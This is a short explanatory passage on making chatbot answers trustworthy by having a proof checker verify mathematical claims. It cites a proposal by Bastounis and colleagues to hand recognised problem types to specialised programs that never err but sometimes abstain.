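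Where a program can check answers, the operator doesn't have to rely on the model's confidence. If a system outputs a mathematical claim only after a correct proof checker has accepted its proof, the claim follows from the axioms even if the model that wrote the proof is unreliable. Bastounis and colleagues suggest that chatbots could similarly pass recognised types of problem to a specialised program that is never wrong but sometimes abstains. Developers could add such programs one subject at a time. For facts about a birthday or a court case, the closest equivalent is to search for a reliable record, which may still be wrong.
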